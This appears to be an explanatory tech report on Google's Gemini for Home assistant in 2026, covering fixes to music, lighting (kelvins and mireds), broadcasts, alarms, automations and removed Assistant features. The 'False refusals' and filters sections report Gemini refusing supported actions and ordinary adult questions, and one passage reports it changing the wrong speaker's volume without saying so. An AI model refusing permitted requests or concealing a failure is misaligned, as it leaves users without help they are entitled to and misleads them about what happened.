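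A system that accepts roughly correct names may play the wrong playlist. If someone has playlists called "Run" and "Rain" and the system mishears one, it may play the other, whereas a system that requires exact names will fail. People in a noisy kitchen will probably prefer approximate matching, but it doesn't help someone who always says the exact name, and may occasionally give them the wrong playlist.

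BGR's *Google Home Just Added 7 Cool New And Improved Features* reports that Google again worked on accuracy for Spotify, along with YouTube, in late June. That update was also supposed to improve shuffling and let people ask Gemini about the current song, such as who performed it. Spotify users therefore heard in June and again in August that Gemini had become better at playing what they asked for. Google may have fixed different errors each time. Without success rates, nobody outside the company can tell how often requests were failing or how much either update helped.

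Some music requests would have failed even if Gemini had understood them perfectly. Google said in May that it had worked with Apple to get Apple Music playing on Google's speakers again, which suggests that the fault lay in the connection between the two companies' services. Spotify had an outage in late July, which Android Authority mentioned in its report on the 5 August update. The outage ended before the Spotify change arrived, but some of the frustration with Spotify in August may have been left over from it.

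### Controlling music once it is playing

After August, Google's music fixes mostly concerned what happens once a song has started. Droid Life reprinted one of Google's examples from 2 September, the combined request "Skip this song and turn on the backyard lights". Such a request is useful only if the assistant knows what is playing and on which speaker, and Google spent much of the autumn working on faults where it didn't.

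The clearest example is the bug in which Gemini said nothing was playing when people asked it to stop music they could hear. Keverenge reported on 25 November that Google had fixed it. Gemini had presumably recognized the request but failed to find anything to stop. To find the music, it has to check a record of what each speaker is doing. That record could be out of date or leave out music started from a phone, but Google did not explain what had gone wrong.

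A related fault affected requests to change the volume on a speaker in another room. If Gemini couldn't find that speaker, it sometimes changed the volume on the one the person was talking to, according to Google's notes of 29 October, reprinted in *Google Home App Gets One of the Biggest Updates We've Seen* (Kellen, 2026). A person in the kitchen who asked for quieter music in a child's bedroom might have heard the kitchen speaker go quiet and assumed that Gemini had misunderstood the room, when it had actually failed to find the bedroom speaker and hadn't said so.

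The same notes covered requests to move music between rooms, such as "move Mozart to the living room" or "bring the music here". The second is harder, because "here" means the speaker that heard the command and "the music" could be playing anywhere in the home. Gemini has to identify both, then stop the music in one place and start it in the other, preferably at the same point in the song.

Google worked on these transfers again on 25 November. Schenck (2026) reported in *Google Home is sorting out issues with speakers, cameras, lights, and more* that moving music between devices should be more consistent. The October change concerned understanding the request, so the November one may have addressed the transfer itself. That month, Google also fixed a problem with setting up two Google Home Speakers as a stereo pair, in which one plays the left channel and the other the right.

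Google also made two fixes to sleep timers, which stop the music after a set time. In October it fixed what it called a rare fault that made Gemini confuse them with ordinary timers and alarms. In November, according to Keverenge, it fixed rare cases in which Gemini had not set the sleep timer at all, a fault that is easy to miss because the user may be asleep when the music should stop.

Speaker groups, which play the same music on several speakers at once, had been disappearing for some people. Schenck (2026) reported in *Google's got some big updates landing for pretty much everything* that Google fixed this on 29 October with new software for the speakers themselves. Google also promised smoother streaming, better volume controls, and speakers that appear sooner when people want to send music to them from a phone. A request to play music on a missing group fails even if Gemini understands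 it, so people may have blamed the new assistant for faults in the speakers' own software.

### Asking for 2,700 kelvins

The lighting change is easier to check because the user asks for a specific number, as in Google's sample command, "Hey Google, make the living room lights 2700 kelvins." Android Authority treated setting a specific colour temperature by voice as new. Google described it as "better" control, so Gemini may already have accepted looser requests such as "warm white". The automation editor in the Google Home app had been able to set a light's colour or colour temperature since 2 February.

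Colour temperature describes white light by comparing it with the glow of a hot object. An ideal object heated to 2,700 kelvins, or about 2,430°C, gives off the yellowish white of an old-fashioned light bulb. At around 6,500 kelvins the light is bluish, like an overcast sky. The scale feels backwards to many people, because lower temperatures produce what they call warmer light.

Many smart bulbs, including those that use the Matter standard, do not take the figure in kelvins. They use mireds, which someone can calculate by dividing one million by the temperature in kelvins:

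mireds = 1,000,000 ÷ kelvins

In Google's example, 1,000,000 ÷ 2,700 is about 370.4, and the bulb receives 370. Converting that back gives about 2,703 kelvins, and nobody would see the three-kelvin difference.

Mireds are useful because equal steps in mireds look more nearly equal to the eye than equal steps in kelvins. Going from 2,700 to 3,000 kelvins is a change of 37 mireds, which most people would notice side by side. Going from 6,000 to 6,300 kelvins is also a change of 300 kelvins, but it is only eight mireds and much harder to see.

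Either Google's software or the bulb maker's has to do the conversion, and a mistake would be obvious. If a bulb received the value 2,700 in mireds, that would mean about 370 kelvins, slightly below the boiling point of water. Nothing that cool gives off visible light, so the bulb would have to reject the instruction or produce the nearest colour it could.

A bulb's range also limits which color temperatures it can produce. A common range, 153 to 500 mireds, covers white light from about 6,500 kelvins down to 2,000. If someone asks for 1,800 kelvins, the assistant can refuse or set the bulb to 2,000, ideally telling the user. "The living room lights" might include three bulbs with different ranges and an old one that can only turn on and off. Google has not explained how Gemini handles a room like that, and the same sample command can work fully in one home and only partly in another.

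### Colours by description

Gemini could already choose colours from much vaguer requests. On 31 March Google said that people no longer needed to know a colour's exact name and could ask for "the color of the ocean", "the glow of the moon" or the colour of their favourite sports team. On 27 May it extended colour control to some devices other than lights, and gave "Make the humidifier blue" as an example.

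A language model suits this kind of request, but there is no single correct answer. One person might picture the ocean as turquoise and another as dark grey, and a sports team may have two colours. If the assistant chooses a different blue from one day to the next, that is arguably not an error, but it will annoy users who preferred the earlier colour.

The August change serves the opposite need, for an exact setting. Someone who wants the reading lamp to match the ceiling light can set both to the same color temperature and expect the same result every evening. A number also avoids the ambiguity of "warmer". One of Google's sample commands in May was "Make the living room a little warmer", which it presented as a small adjustment to a setting. That could refer to the heating or the lights, while "2,700 kelvins" almost certainly refers to the lights.

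Few people think about their lights in kelvins, so the new command for setting an exact colour temperature will mostly help those who have read the figure on a bulb's packaging or already set their lights this way in an app. T3 reported that some users were having more trouble than before turning lights off, which the command does not address.

### The lights that switched themselves on

Nine days before the update, some people found that opening the Google Home app on an iPhone or iPad turned on lights around the house, according to Android Authority's *A strange Google Home app bug is automatically switching on smart lights* (2026). When they switched the lights off, the lights came back on within seconds. The reports involved bulbs, dimmers and light strips from Philips Hue, Govee, Tapo, Kasa and other brands.

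There was no good remedy at first. Some people forced the app to close or disconnected their lighting accounts from Google, and others unplugged the lights. Google's Android app and website worked normally. The fault affected several brands of lights but only one version of the app, so Google, not the lights' makers, almost certainly caused it.

Google fixed the smart light problem quickly. Android Authority published its first report at 7:19 a.m. New York time on 11 August, and by 5:33 p.m. it had published a second, *Google Home's rogue smart light problem should now be fixed* (2026). Google's Reddit account had said the company "resolved an issue that was causing some lights to turn on/off without user ...". The person who started the Reddit discussion confirmed that their lights were back to normal. Google did not give a cause at the time.

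The bug that made lights turn on by themselves was in the phone app, not the voice assistant, and the August voice update did not fix it. Android Authority opened its 20 August report by recalling the bug, so readers could easily have mistaken the new command for adjusting the shade of white light for part of the fix. People who had just experienced the bug also had some reason to be unimpressed by the new command.

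### Other faults with lights

Colour controls have failed at least twice in 2026, once before the August update and once after it. In April, some people could still dim their lights and turn them on and off in the Google Home app, but could no longer change the colour there. Android Authority reported on 6 May, in *Google Home's RGB lighting controls should be back to normal now* (2026), that Google said it had solved the problem.

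The October failure was broader. *Google Home can once again change smart light colors for you* (Gangwar, 2026) described a Reddit user who could not change the colour of lights from several makers through the app, a Nest device or a routine. Since all three methods failed, the fault was probably in something they share, not in Gemini's understanding of speech. Google announced a fix within about a day, and another Reddit user said it worked.

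The October reports were about colours, and it is unclear whether requests for a particular colour temperature also failed. Still, a command as simple as "make the lamp blue" failed for some people less than seven weeks after Google introduced a more precise one.

*Google is working to fix two more frustrating Home bugs* (Keverenge, 2026) reported on 24 September that one user's Nest Mini speakers had stopped controlling lights with Swedish names, although lights with English names still worked. The user was still on Google Assistant, so the switch to Gemini did not cause this fault. Google confirmed the fault and promised a fix within 24 to 48 hours.

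Google addressed turning lights off by dimming them in two separate fixes. In May, it said that voice commands such as "set brightness to 0" would turn lights off more consistently. But sliding the brightness to zero in the app could still leave the bulb glowing at its lowest setting. In the 30 September notes that Kellen reprinted, Google said the slider would now send an explicit off command. Someone who tried both methods over the summer could reasonably have thought the problems were a single fault.

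Google also made smaller changes to lighting. Since 5 August its speakers have played a different confirmation sound when people turn off or dim the lights. Oberoi reported that the company redesigned the app's controls for lights, plugs and switches in October. In November it began giving iPhone users a new colour wheel, which should make it easier to pick a precise colour by hand.

### Broadcasting a message in two steps

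A broadcast plays a spoken message on the other speakers and displays in a home. Before 20 August, people had to give Gemini the command and the message together, as in "OK Google, broadcast dinner is ready." Since the update, they can say "OK Google, broadcast message" and then give the message in a separate command.

The older way of broadcasting still works, so people don't have to change their habits. Google wrote in its notes, "Now it works both ways." T3 described broadcasting as something people now do in two parts, which could give the impression that the change is required.

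Android Authority described the change differently, saying that people once had to broadcast a message and respond to it in one long request, but can now follow the broadcast with a reply. Google's text does not mention replies. In it, the same person gives both commands, and the second contains the original message. Anyone who expected the update to let a child upstairs answer a broadcast from the kitchen would have been looking for a feature that Google had not announced.

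Google did not say why it added the second form, but T3 wrote that long requests could be hard for Gemini to follow and often led to miscommunication. In the single-sentence form, Gemini has to separate the command from the message, which may itself sound like a command. "Broadcast turn off the TV and come downstairs" could be one message for everyone to hear, or two requests, one to broadcast something and one to turn off a television. The risk of confusion may have grown as Google added support for several commands at once.

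If the person first says only "broadcast message", Gemini can treat everything in the next command as the message. This also gives people a moment to think about what to say. When the command and message were in a single sentence, the assistant might mistake a pause after "broadcast" for the end of the command.

The two-step form does not remove that risk altogether, because Gemini still has to detect when the message is over. If a parent says "dinner's ready", pauses, and then adds "and bring your plates down", only the first half may reach the bedrooms. The two-step form also takes longer, so the old form is probably still better for short messages.

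The August change made broadcasts easier to dictate, but delivery remained slow enough for Google to work on it in the autumn. In the update that Keverenge reported on 12 November, Google said that broadcasts would start playing sooner on speakers and displays. Keverenge wrote that the feature had previously struggled to deliver announcements, but didn't say whether they had arrived late or not at all.

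## Alarms, timers and home automations

TechRadar reported on 21 August that setting an alarm was still hit-or-miss in the household of one Reddit user, who wrote that "the move to Gemini has been rough for us". Another user still had trouble creating and scheduling basic automations for a thermostat. TechRadar's report does not make clear whether the alarms failed to set or failed to ring, or whether the second user was using the phone app or a speaker.

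Both people complained in the week of a worldwide outage of Google's speakers and displays, which began late on 17 August. Android Authority's *Widespread outage hits Google Home and Nest devices around the world* (2026) described frozen screens, slow voice responses and failed automations. Android Authority could still control devices manually from the phone app during the outage. Google resolved the problem the next day.

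For several days, some people could not set alarms by voice. According to Android Authority's *Google Home made users say the weirdest thing to set an alarm* (2026), speakers did not respond to commands such as "Hey Google, set an alarm for 8:30 AM". Some people found that alarms for an exact hour still worked. Others got around the problem by asking for an alarm first and giving the time when prompted, or by saying "Hey Google, hi" before the command. Since 8:00 could work when 8:30 did not, the fault was probably in how Google's software read the time, not in the alarm clock. Google fixed the problem on 25 August.

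That fault affected Google Assistant as well as Gemini, so a household's switch to Gemini can't have caused it. The fault may explain some of the complaints about alarms that week. But the Reddit user blamed the move to Gemini, and Google had been fixing Gemini's alarms since March.

### What the assistant has to get right

To carry out "Wake me up at seven on weekdays", the assistant has to interpret seven as 7 a.m., save an alarm that repeats from Monday to Friday, and sound it on time and loudly enough. It then has to respond to "stop" or "snooze" from someone who is half asleep. In a home with several speakers, the alarm also has to stop on all of them. Kiplinger's *Google Smart Home Devices Are Glitching and Users Are Frustrated* reported alarms that kept sounding in other rooms after people had turned them off.

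People may not learn that an alarm has failed until they wake up late, whereas they notice at once when a light doesn't turn on. A spoken confirmation such as "Alarm set for 7 AM" lets them catch a wrong time but doesn't guarantee that the alarm will sound. The consequences can be worse than waking up late because, as Kiplinger points out, some people use these alarms as medication reminders.

People also use alarms often enough for a low failure rate to matter. If 99% of alarms worked, someone who relied on a speaker for 250 working mornings a year would miss two or three, which would be poor even for a cheap bedside clock. If 95% worked, they would miss 12 or 13. Google has not published the real rate.

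### The repairs to alarms and timers

Google's announcements name these faults:

| Date in 2026 | What Google said it had fixed or improved |
|---|---|
| 17 March | Recurring alarms and timers, and snoozing |
| 5 May | Alarms set for the morning instead of the evening, or the reverse |
| 27 May | Keeping track of running timers, and knowing which timer or alarm to change or cancel |
| 5 August | Answers about how much time is left, and the choice of a 12-hour or 24-hour clock |
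| 25 August | Alarms that people could not set by voice |
| 2 September | A fault in creating or editing alarms |
| 29 October | Alarms and timers with their volume set to zero, and confusion between sleep timers, ordinary timers and alarms |
| 12 November | Sleep timers that Gemini had not set |

The March fixes covered very basic functions. Google gave "Wake me up on weekdays at 7 AM" and "Snooze until 10 AM" as examples of commands that people could now use. On the same day, it announced that Gemini could set an alarm for the start of a particular match, which requires looking up the match time.

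Confusing morning and evening is a particularly bad error because an alarm meant for 7 a.m. won't sound until 7 p.m. A simple rule is to choose the next time the clock will show the requested hour. This works at bedtime but less well at 3 p.m., when "set an alarm for six" could mean that evening or the next morning. Google said in May that it had fixed these mix-ups.

The August change was related to the earlier one but probably didn't repeat it. In a 5 August note reprinted by Droid Life, Google said the assistant now understood whether a person used a 12-hour or 24-hour clock. This would have mattered more to people in France or Japan, where the 24-hour clock is common in timetables and other writing, than to most Americans.

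With timers, Gemini may also have to identify which of several a person means. A cook with one timer running for pasta and two for bread may say "cancel the timer". In May, Google said Gemini had become better at this and suggested "Pause all my bread timers" as a test. It also said people could ask how much time was left and, a few minutes later, just ask "how about now?"

The assistant can understand that second question only if it remembers the first. Google extended this memory to 15 minutes across Gemini for Home on 23 July, according to a changelog reprinted by Droid Life. Someone roasting a chicken for longer than that might still have to repeat the full question, but the timer keeps running either way.

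On 5 August, Google improved the accuracy of answers about the time left on a timer. It didn't give a cause for the earlier errors, but the calculation is only a subtraction, so the assistant may sometimes have read the wrong timer or repeated an old answer. The same update made it more reliable to set a timer by description, such as one "for cooking a soft-boiled egg". The assistant has to choose the number of minutes for these timers itself, so the result may not suit every user.

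Schoon, in *Google Home update fixes alarms, improves media & smart home voice controls*, reported that the September fix addressed a fault that had stopped some people from creating or editing alarms and lists. Google had told Reddit users a week earlier, in August, that alarms were working again. Either the company was listing that same repair in its public notes, or some people still had trouble after it.

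October's silent alarms were a new kind of fault in these announcements. Gemini could understand the command, save the right time and confirm it, but the user would still hear nothing. According to the notes that Kellen reprinted, Google's fix raises the alarm to match the speaker's general volume, so someone who turns the speaker down to fall asleep to quiet music may get a quiet alarm too.

In May, Google worked on confusion over which timer a person meant, and in October it worked on a similar problem with sleep timers. When Gemini failed to set a sleep timer, the failure looked more like the August alarm fault to the user. But the August fault also affected Google Assistant, so the two probably had different causes.

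### Lists and reminders

Lists can also fail without warning, and people may find out only when they are in the shop. On 13 April, Google said it had fixed several faults that made Gemini wrongly report that a list or note did not exist, or that kept spoken changes from appearing on the screen. It also improved Gemini's ability to identify which list a person meant. The May upgrade to Gemini 3.1 was supposed to stop it creating a duplicate list when someone used a slightly different name, such as "groceries" for a list called "grocery shopping".

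In late August, some people could not view or use their lists. Google's first reply was confusing because it mentioned only a fix for "some UI issues". Android Authority reported that Google later said the UI and list issues were separate, and then said it had fixed the lists too.

Oberoi reported on 2 September that Google had also fixed a problem with adding items to lists in Google Keep, its note-taking app. Some people therefore had trouble reaching their lists in the spring and again in the summer. The April repair had not necessarily failed, because the earlier fault seems to have been partly in Gemini's answers, while the later one also affected what people could see on their devices.

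Google has announced fewer specific repairs to reminders. On 2 March it announced a general improvement to reliability that included reminders, and in May it suggested "Set a reminder to water the plants every two weeks" as a request Gemini 3.1 could handle. A reminder like that has to repeat correctly for months, and the user may not notice if it fails to go off.

### How a thermostat automation works

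An automation has a trigger, which Google calls a starter, and at least one action. It can also have conditions, which limit when it runs. Suppose a household wants the heating on before breakfast. The starter is 6:30 a.m., the condition is that someone is home, and the action sets the thermostat to 70°F.

Google checks the condition only when the starter occurs. If the house is empty at 6:30, the heating won't come on, even when someone returns at 7:00. The household could add "when someone is home" as a second starter, since any one starter is enough. But unless the household also restricted the hours, the thermostat would then go to 70°F whenever someone came home to an empty house, even on a warm afternoon.

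Conditions are another place where users can make mistakes when setting up an automation. Google lets users choose whether all the conditions must be true or just one. If the household wants heating only on weekdays when someone is home, it needs "all". With "any", the heating would come on every weekday, even if the house was empty, and at weekends whenever someone was home. The household would also need a second automation to turn the temperature down again.

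Google officially supported the breakfast example when the Reddit user complained. Google's *Supported automation starters, conditions & actions* gives 1 October 2025 as the start date of support for setting a thermostat's temperature or mode. An automation could also start when the temperature reached a chosen level, but Google described thermostat support as incomplete and promised more. For example, a reading from a temperature sensor could start an automation but could not be a condition, so a user could not directly write "At 10 p.m., if the bedroom is above 75°F, turn on the fan."

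If the Reddit user only wanted a certain temperature at a certain time, the cause was probably a fault, a setting or a confusing screen. The thermostat may not have accepted every command if it came from another maker, or the user may have lacked the level of access to the home needed to create automations. Google also warned that having many devices could make creating and editing automations slower.

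Google allows times and days as both starters and conditions in an automation, so a person could mistakenly enter "6:30 a.m." as a condition and leave the starter empty. The automation would look correct but never run, because a condition limits when an automation may run but doesn't set it off. Droid Life reprinted Google's announcement on 23 July of an alert for people who save an automation with conditions and no starter. Anyone who had saved one before then might reasonably have concluded that scheduling was broken.

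### Writing an automation by hand or with Gemini

In the manual editor, people choose each starter, condition and action from menus in the Google Home app. This takes longer than describing the result they want, but they can see what they have chosen. Most of the editor is free, although starters that recognise familiar faces require a Google Home Premium subscription.

Help me create, a Gemini tool in the same app, creates an automation from a typed or spoken description. In one of Google's examples, Gemini has to extract from a single sentence a starter (11 p.m.), a condition (someone is home) and four actions: turning off the lights, turning off the television, setting the temperature to 68 degrees and announcing bedtime on every speaker. The user then reviews the result, corrects it if necessary and saves it. Ask Home, the app's Gemini search box, can also create automations from a conversation.

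"Help me create" requires a Premium subscription, and only adults who administer the home can use it. It helps people who know what they want but not where to find it in the menus. It also accepts vague goals such as "Help me sleep better" and can make an automation that runs once and then deletes itself.

However, Google had added many options to the manual editor that its Gemini tools could not yet use. On 24 August the differences included these:

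| What a household might want | Manual editor | Help me create and Ask Home |
|---|---|---|
| Set a thermostat at a chosen time | Yes | Yes |
| Start when the temperature reaches a level | Yes | Yes |
| Start when the humidity reaches a level | Yes | Not yet |
| Start when a sensor detects a leak or an open window | Yes | Not yet |
| Start with a double press of a wall switch | Yes | Not yet |
| Start when a washing machine stops | Yes | Not yet |
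| Set a light to a particular colour or shade of white | Yes | Not yet |
| Use a gradual wake-up light | Yes | Not yet |
| Arm a security system | Yes | Not yet |
| Send a robot vacuum back to its dock | Yes | Not yet |

Some of these gaps had lasted since January. A Google product manager promised in a forum post that the wider options would come to both Gemini tools "soon", and Google made the same promise about a further group on 17 March. Five months later, Google still listed them as unavailable in those tools. The forum post also included a Google designer's automation, which turns fans on and off as the temperature or humidity changes. In August, a subscriber could not have created the humidity part with Help me create.

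Google kept adding more ambitious features. In May, it let automations start when a camera saw something the user had described, such as "Raccoon near trash bin". But the Gemini tools still could not write an automation that started when an ordinary sensor detected an open window. People who wanted simple automations had some reason to feel that Google had its priorities wrong, though they could create most of them in the manual editor.

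Google's documentation also made it hard to tell what the manual editor could do. In a guide to the editor, Google told users that it supported the same starters, conditions and actions as Help me create, but Google's more detailed list contradicted this. That list was also inconsistent, as it included light colours as an option in the editor but put colour changes among the features "currently not supported".

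When Help me create fails, the error message may not identify which part of the prompt caused the problem. The app may just display that "some features may not be available yet" and suggest trying another prompt. If Gemini does produce an automation, the automation may include a device the household doesn't own or a value the device can't accept. Users can save an automation with these errors but can't turn it on until they fix them. Other errors come from missing information, such as the home's address.

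This kind of task also seems harder for a language model than immediate control, and it was Gemini 3.1 Pro's weakest area in SMH-Bench. Users should catch some of the mistakes Google's tool makes when they review an automation before saving it, but only if they know what a correct one looks like.

People with more technical knowledge can write automations as code in a script editor on Google's website. Google also offers a Gemini tool for writing these scripts, which it labels experimental. Google's *Create home automation scripts with AI* warns that the scripts may not work or may have unexpected results, and tells users to test every part.

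Google also kept its previous automation editor for features it had not moved to the new one. People could go back to it to work around some gaps, but there they could run, not change, automations made in the new editor.

### Why working automations broke

A saved automation can run without a language model. For example, one that sets a thermostat to 70°F at 6:30 a.m. only has to send a fixed instruction. A household's switch to Gemini should not affect it much, although it can still fail if the internet connection, Google's service or the thermostat maker's service is down. For this reason, Google warns users not to rely on automations for safety.

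An automation depends on the voice assistant when it starts with a spoken phrase or when one of its actions is a typed command for the assistant to interpret. Both can work differently after the assistant changes, even if nobody has edited the automation. This probably explains why some people found that routines they had used for a long time stopped working after they accepted Gemini.

TedTheDev, the forum user whose morning playlist stopped working, had both problems. The user had set some lighting automations to run on a single word, such as "laundry". After the switch, Gemini sometimes replied "What about laundry?" instead of running the automation. At other times the display showed that it was thinking and then nothing happened. TedTheDev also had a broken automation that was meant to turn off the television, turn on the kitchen light and, five minutes later, light the stairs and study.

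The user had already told the system what the word should do, although asking about laundry was a sensible response to a one-word remark. A dependable assistant would check the household's saved phrases before treating the word as conversation. A longer phrase might have worked better because it gives the assistant more to match, and TedTheDev did repair four automations. But the user complained that the playlist automation had broken twice, so new wording did not always fix the problem permanently.

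Google announced improvements to spoken starting phrases in March and April. The March announcement came at about the same time as TedTheDev's posts, so those posts can't show how well the improvement worked. In February, Google had added ready-made actions to the editor, such as playing music or announcing the weather. People can choose these common commands from a menu instead of typing their own, which should leave less room for misinterpretation.

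The main fix for typed commands was the 30 September change that Kellen reported, which made Gemini handle them the same way as spoken ones. Before that, trying a command aloud did not reliably show whether it would work in an automation.

In early August, Google also fixed a light ring that kept pulsing on its Home Speaker after a routine had finished. In September, it alphabetized the starters, conditions and actions in the app's automation editor and, according to Oberoi, hid routines that people had marked private in other companies' apps. The September changes should make automations easier to find and write, but they would not have fixed one that failed to run.

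In November, Keverenge (2026) reported in *Google Home gets more reliable Gemini commands* that personal AI agents could create and update household automations through an early-access connection to Google Home, so people could use an assistant other than Gemini to write their rules. The same update let people with several Nest thermostats put them all into the energy-saving Eco mode with one press. This is convenient for someone leaving the house, but it still requires a button press, so it doesn't help with a schedule that won't save or run.

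## Simple questions and missing Assistant features

TechRadar also quoted a user with several Google devices who had reset them four times and said Gemini still could not answer simple questions such as "how long to cook a sweet potato". TechRadar did not report how Gemini failed. Refusing, answering a different question and saying nothing would each suggest a different fault.

Google invites this kind of question on its help page, which suggests asking what to cook with bread, tomatoes and cheese, or what to substitute for vanilla in a cake. The sweet potato question is slightly ambiguous, because a whole one takes about 45 minutes to an hour in the oven but only a few minutes in a microwave. Gemini could reasonably give both times or ask which appliance the person plans to use. In November 2025 Google advised people to try again "with more specifics" if Gemini misunderstood them, but most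 people would expect an answer to the question as this user asked it.

The four resets make it less likely that the speakers themselves are at fault. A reset clears a speaker's stored data, and the owner then has to set it up again. It does not change the language model, which runs on Google's servers, or the content filters, which Google applies to the home.

### Misheard questions and failed searches

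Gemini may have misheard the question or mistaken it for another kind of request. TechRadar mentions that Gemini had taken some other commands for music requests, and it could have mistaken "sweet potato" for a song title. It could also have taken "how long" as a request for a timer. But a single misheard word should not usually matter. An Android Authority reviewer found that Gemini could understand a garbled cooking question from the rest of the sentence, and that it did this "time after time" with requests the reviewer would not have tried on Google Assistant.

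The same reviewer later repeated a question about blanching broccoli. Gemini recognized every word this time but gave a completely different answer from a few days before. According to 9to5Google's *Gemini for Home voice assistant starts rolling out in Early Access*, Google warned users at launch that they might get two different but "still helpful" answers to the same question. Different answers are fine for dinner ideas, but if two cooking times differ a lot, at least one is probably wrong.

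A failed web search is another possible cause. Gemini can answer some questions from its training but has to search for current information. In November 2025 Google reduced cases in which Gemini wrongly said "I couldn't find any recent news". Gemini should not have needed a search to say how long a sweet potato takes to cook, since the answer doesn't change, but it may have tried one anyway.

Google had worked on Gemini for Home's answers several times before the complaint. It switched to newer Gemini models for them on 2 March, and on 27 May it promised more complete replies about general knowledge, weather and sports. One of its sample questions in May was "Can dogs eat watermelon?", which is about as difficult as the question about the sweet potato.

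*Google Home and Gemini Get 19+ Changes in Fresh Update* (Kellen, 2026) reports that since late November, people with a compatible smart display have been able to tap "Sources" to see which websites Gemini used for an answer. This makes a doubtful cooking time easier to check. It doesn't help people whose speakers have no screen or who got no answer.

### False refusals

In a false refusal, Gemini says it can't do something it supports. Google said on 27 May that it had reduced false refusals for actions such as playing music and controlling lights. Keverenge reported on 12 November that Gemini should also give fewer unhelpful refusals to complex smart home requests. The sweet potato complaint came between the two fixes, so false refusals were still happening then. But Google described both fixes as covering actions rather than questions, and they may not have applied to this user.

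Google has not explained why Gemini refuses requests it can carry out. One likely reason is that a language model has no built-in information about what the product around it can do. Developers have to give it a list of available actions, and if an entry is missing or badly described, the model may treat that action as impossible. Google's list was changing during this period. When Google launched the assistant in October 2025, it said it was "still in the process of upgrading all of our actions", according to 9to5Google.

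A comparison from that December supports this explanation. Android Authority's *Gemini for Home feels like a big downgrade* (2025) describes a YouTube video in which Gemini on a home speaker failed at various commands that Gemini on an Android phone carried out. The phone and the speaker may have used different models, but the simplest reading is that Gemini could do the tasks and Google had not yet made them work properly on speakers. One video can't show how common the failures were, and Google had made many changes by August.

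When Gemini wrongly says "I can't do that", the user will probably believe it and stop asking, even after Google fixes the fault. Users also couldn't reliably check by asking Gemini what it can do, at least until 11 May, when Google said that "What can you do?" would reliably get clear suggestions.

### Filters for guests and children

Gemini may also decline to answer because of a filter on sensitive topics. Each household can apply the filter to guests, to everyone or to nobody, and the default is guests. Children whose voices the speaker recognises always get filtered answers.

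The assistant must identify the speaker before it can apply these settings. It uses Voice Match, which compares the speaker's voice with recordings made by household members. 9to5Google reported that the guest settings limit how Gemini responds to people it doesn't recognise. An adult in the household who has never set up Voice Match, or who has a cold, could therefore get the limited responses meant for guests.

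Google's filters were too strict for some adults at first. On 11 May, Google said it had updated its safeguards so that adults could get more general answers, including recipes for "age-gated beverages", and suggested asking for a margarita. It also told people getting inappropriate responses to check both the response filter and the parental controls in the Google Home app.

The parental controls that Google announced on 13 April filter answers, but households can also use them to limit screen time, pause access to devices and schedule quiet periods when Gemini is unavailable. These limits can apply to supervised accounts and guests or to everyone in the home. If one parent schedules a quiet period for everyone each evening without telling the other, the other may think the speaker is broken.

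A filter is the least likely explanation for the failed sweet potato question. The subject isn't sensitive, and the margarita change had come three months earlier. A quiet period could block any question, but the user would probably have noticed that everything else had stopped working too.

### What Google Assistant lost, and what Gemini brought back

Some requests fail because Google removed the feature. It removed 17 features or groups of features from Google Assistant in 2024 and announced seven removals in 2025, including Family Bell, which was also on the 2024 list. This table covers the removals that mattered most on home speakers and displays. "Not mentioned" means that the feature appears in neither Google's help page for the Gemini assistant nor its release notes up to 8 June 2026.

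| Removed from Google Assistant | Year | In Gemini for Home |
|---|---|---|
| Moving a calendar event by voice | 2024 | Yes, since May 2026 |
| Interpreting a live conversation | 2025 | Yes, but only with Google Home Premium |
| Saved cookbook, recipe videos and step-by-step recipes | 2024 | Partly: recipes by voice and cooking videos on displays |
| Alarms that play music or radio | 2024 | Not mentioned, but an automation can start music at a set time |
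| Stopwatch | 2024 | Not mentioned |
| Family Bell, which made scheduled announcements | 2024 and 2025 | Not mentioned, but an automation can make announcements |
| Daily updates, such as the weather | 2025 | Not mentioned, but an automation can announce the weather |
| Birthday notifications in routines | 2025 | Not mentioned, but people can set a reminder |
| Calling a particular device, or broadcasting to a family group | 2024 | Not mentioned, but broadcasts within the home work |
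| Sending email, video or audio messages | 2024 | Not mentioned |
| Finding, sharing and marking favourite photos by voice | 2025 | Not mentioned |
| Changing photo frame settings by voice | 2025 | Not mentioned |
| Checking travel plans or details of contacts | 2024 | Not mentioned |
| Making payments, reservations or social media posts | 2024 | Not mentioned |
| Playing Google Play Books audiobooks by voice | 2024 | Not mentioned |

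Gemini may support some features that Google doesn't mention. People can find out by asking it, though it could wrongly say that it doesn't support a feature. The status of the audiobook feature is especially unclear because Google included it in an early version of its list of removed features but left it off a later version, which could mean that Assistant got it back.

The other removals included Google Maps' driving mode, support for some car accessories, exercise controls on two Fitbit models and meditation with the Calm app. Google also limited sleep summaries to its own displays, stopped showing commute times automatically and removed caller ID from most calls made on speakers.

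Two lost Assistant features have clearly returned, but only one is free. In early 2024, Assistant users lost the ability to reschedule an appointment by voice. Gemini users got it back more than two years later at no charge, with "Move my workout back an hour" as Google's example. Live interpreting, which was free in Assistant, now works between 30 languages in Gemini Live but requires a subscription and a speaker that can run Live.

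Google said in October 2025 that Gemini for Home supported "all the same actions" as Google Assistant. Even if that was true of most commands, people could still have been disappointed, because Assistant could already do less than at the start of 2024. But Gemini for Home lacked Continued Conversation, the Assistant setting for follow-up questions. Android Authority's *Gemini for Home is missing something Google Assistant users took for granted* (2025) reported that people who switched lost this free feature unless they paid $10 a month for Premium, which includes Gemini Live.

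Google restored Continued Conversation at no charge on 21 April 2026, almost six months after it began rolling out Gemini for Home. The new version works in every language Gemini for Home supports, whereas Google Assistant's version worked only in US English. Complaints in December that the feature was missing were accurate, but they were out of date by August.

### Accounts and speakers left out

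On 27 May, Google opened early access to all existing users in 19 countries but excluded Google Workspace accounts (used by businesses and some families with their own internet domain) and children's accounts supervised through Family Link. According to the release notes, a home that "has one of these accounts" could not opt in. If that wording is literal, a single child's account could keep a whole household on Google Assistant.

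This rule seems to conflict with the parental controls Google had launched for supervised accounts in April. Perhaps it applied only to the person trying to switch the home, or perhaps homes that joined earlier could keep children's accounts, but Google did not explain. In August, Google still told people on its help page to use a personal account, not a Workspace one.

Families with Workspace accounts also had some reason to be confused. On 7 April, Google let them do more in the Google Home app, including inviting people from other domains and setting up the newest Nest cameras. They could run much of their home through Google but could not use its new voice assistant. They will need a solution before Google retires Assistant on home devices in August 2027.

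Older speakers are a smaller problem, since most of the assistant's features work on them. Among Google's models, only the original Google Home, the Google Home Max and the Nest Wifi point still lack Gemini Live.

Whether speakers from other companies get Gemini is less predictable. Grush found that some owners of Insignia and Lenovo devices had received it, but Grush's own Lenovo display and a JBL Link View had not. Because the switch covers the whole home, the household's other devices moved to Gemini while these two stayed on Google Assistant. The JBL still handled basic smart home control fairly well, but it said "I'm sorry, I didn't understand" more often when asked to search for something.

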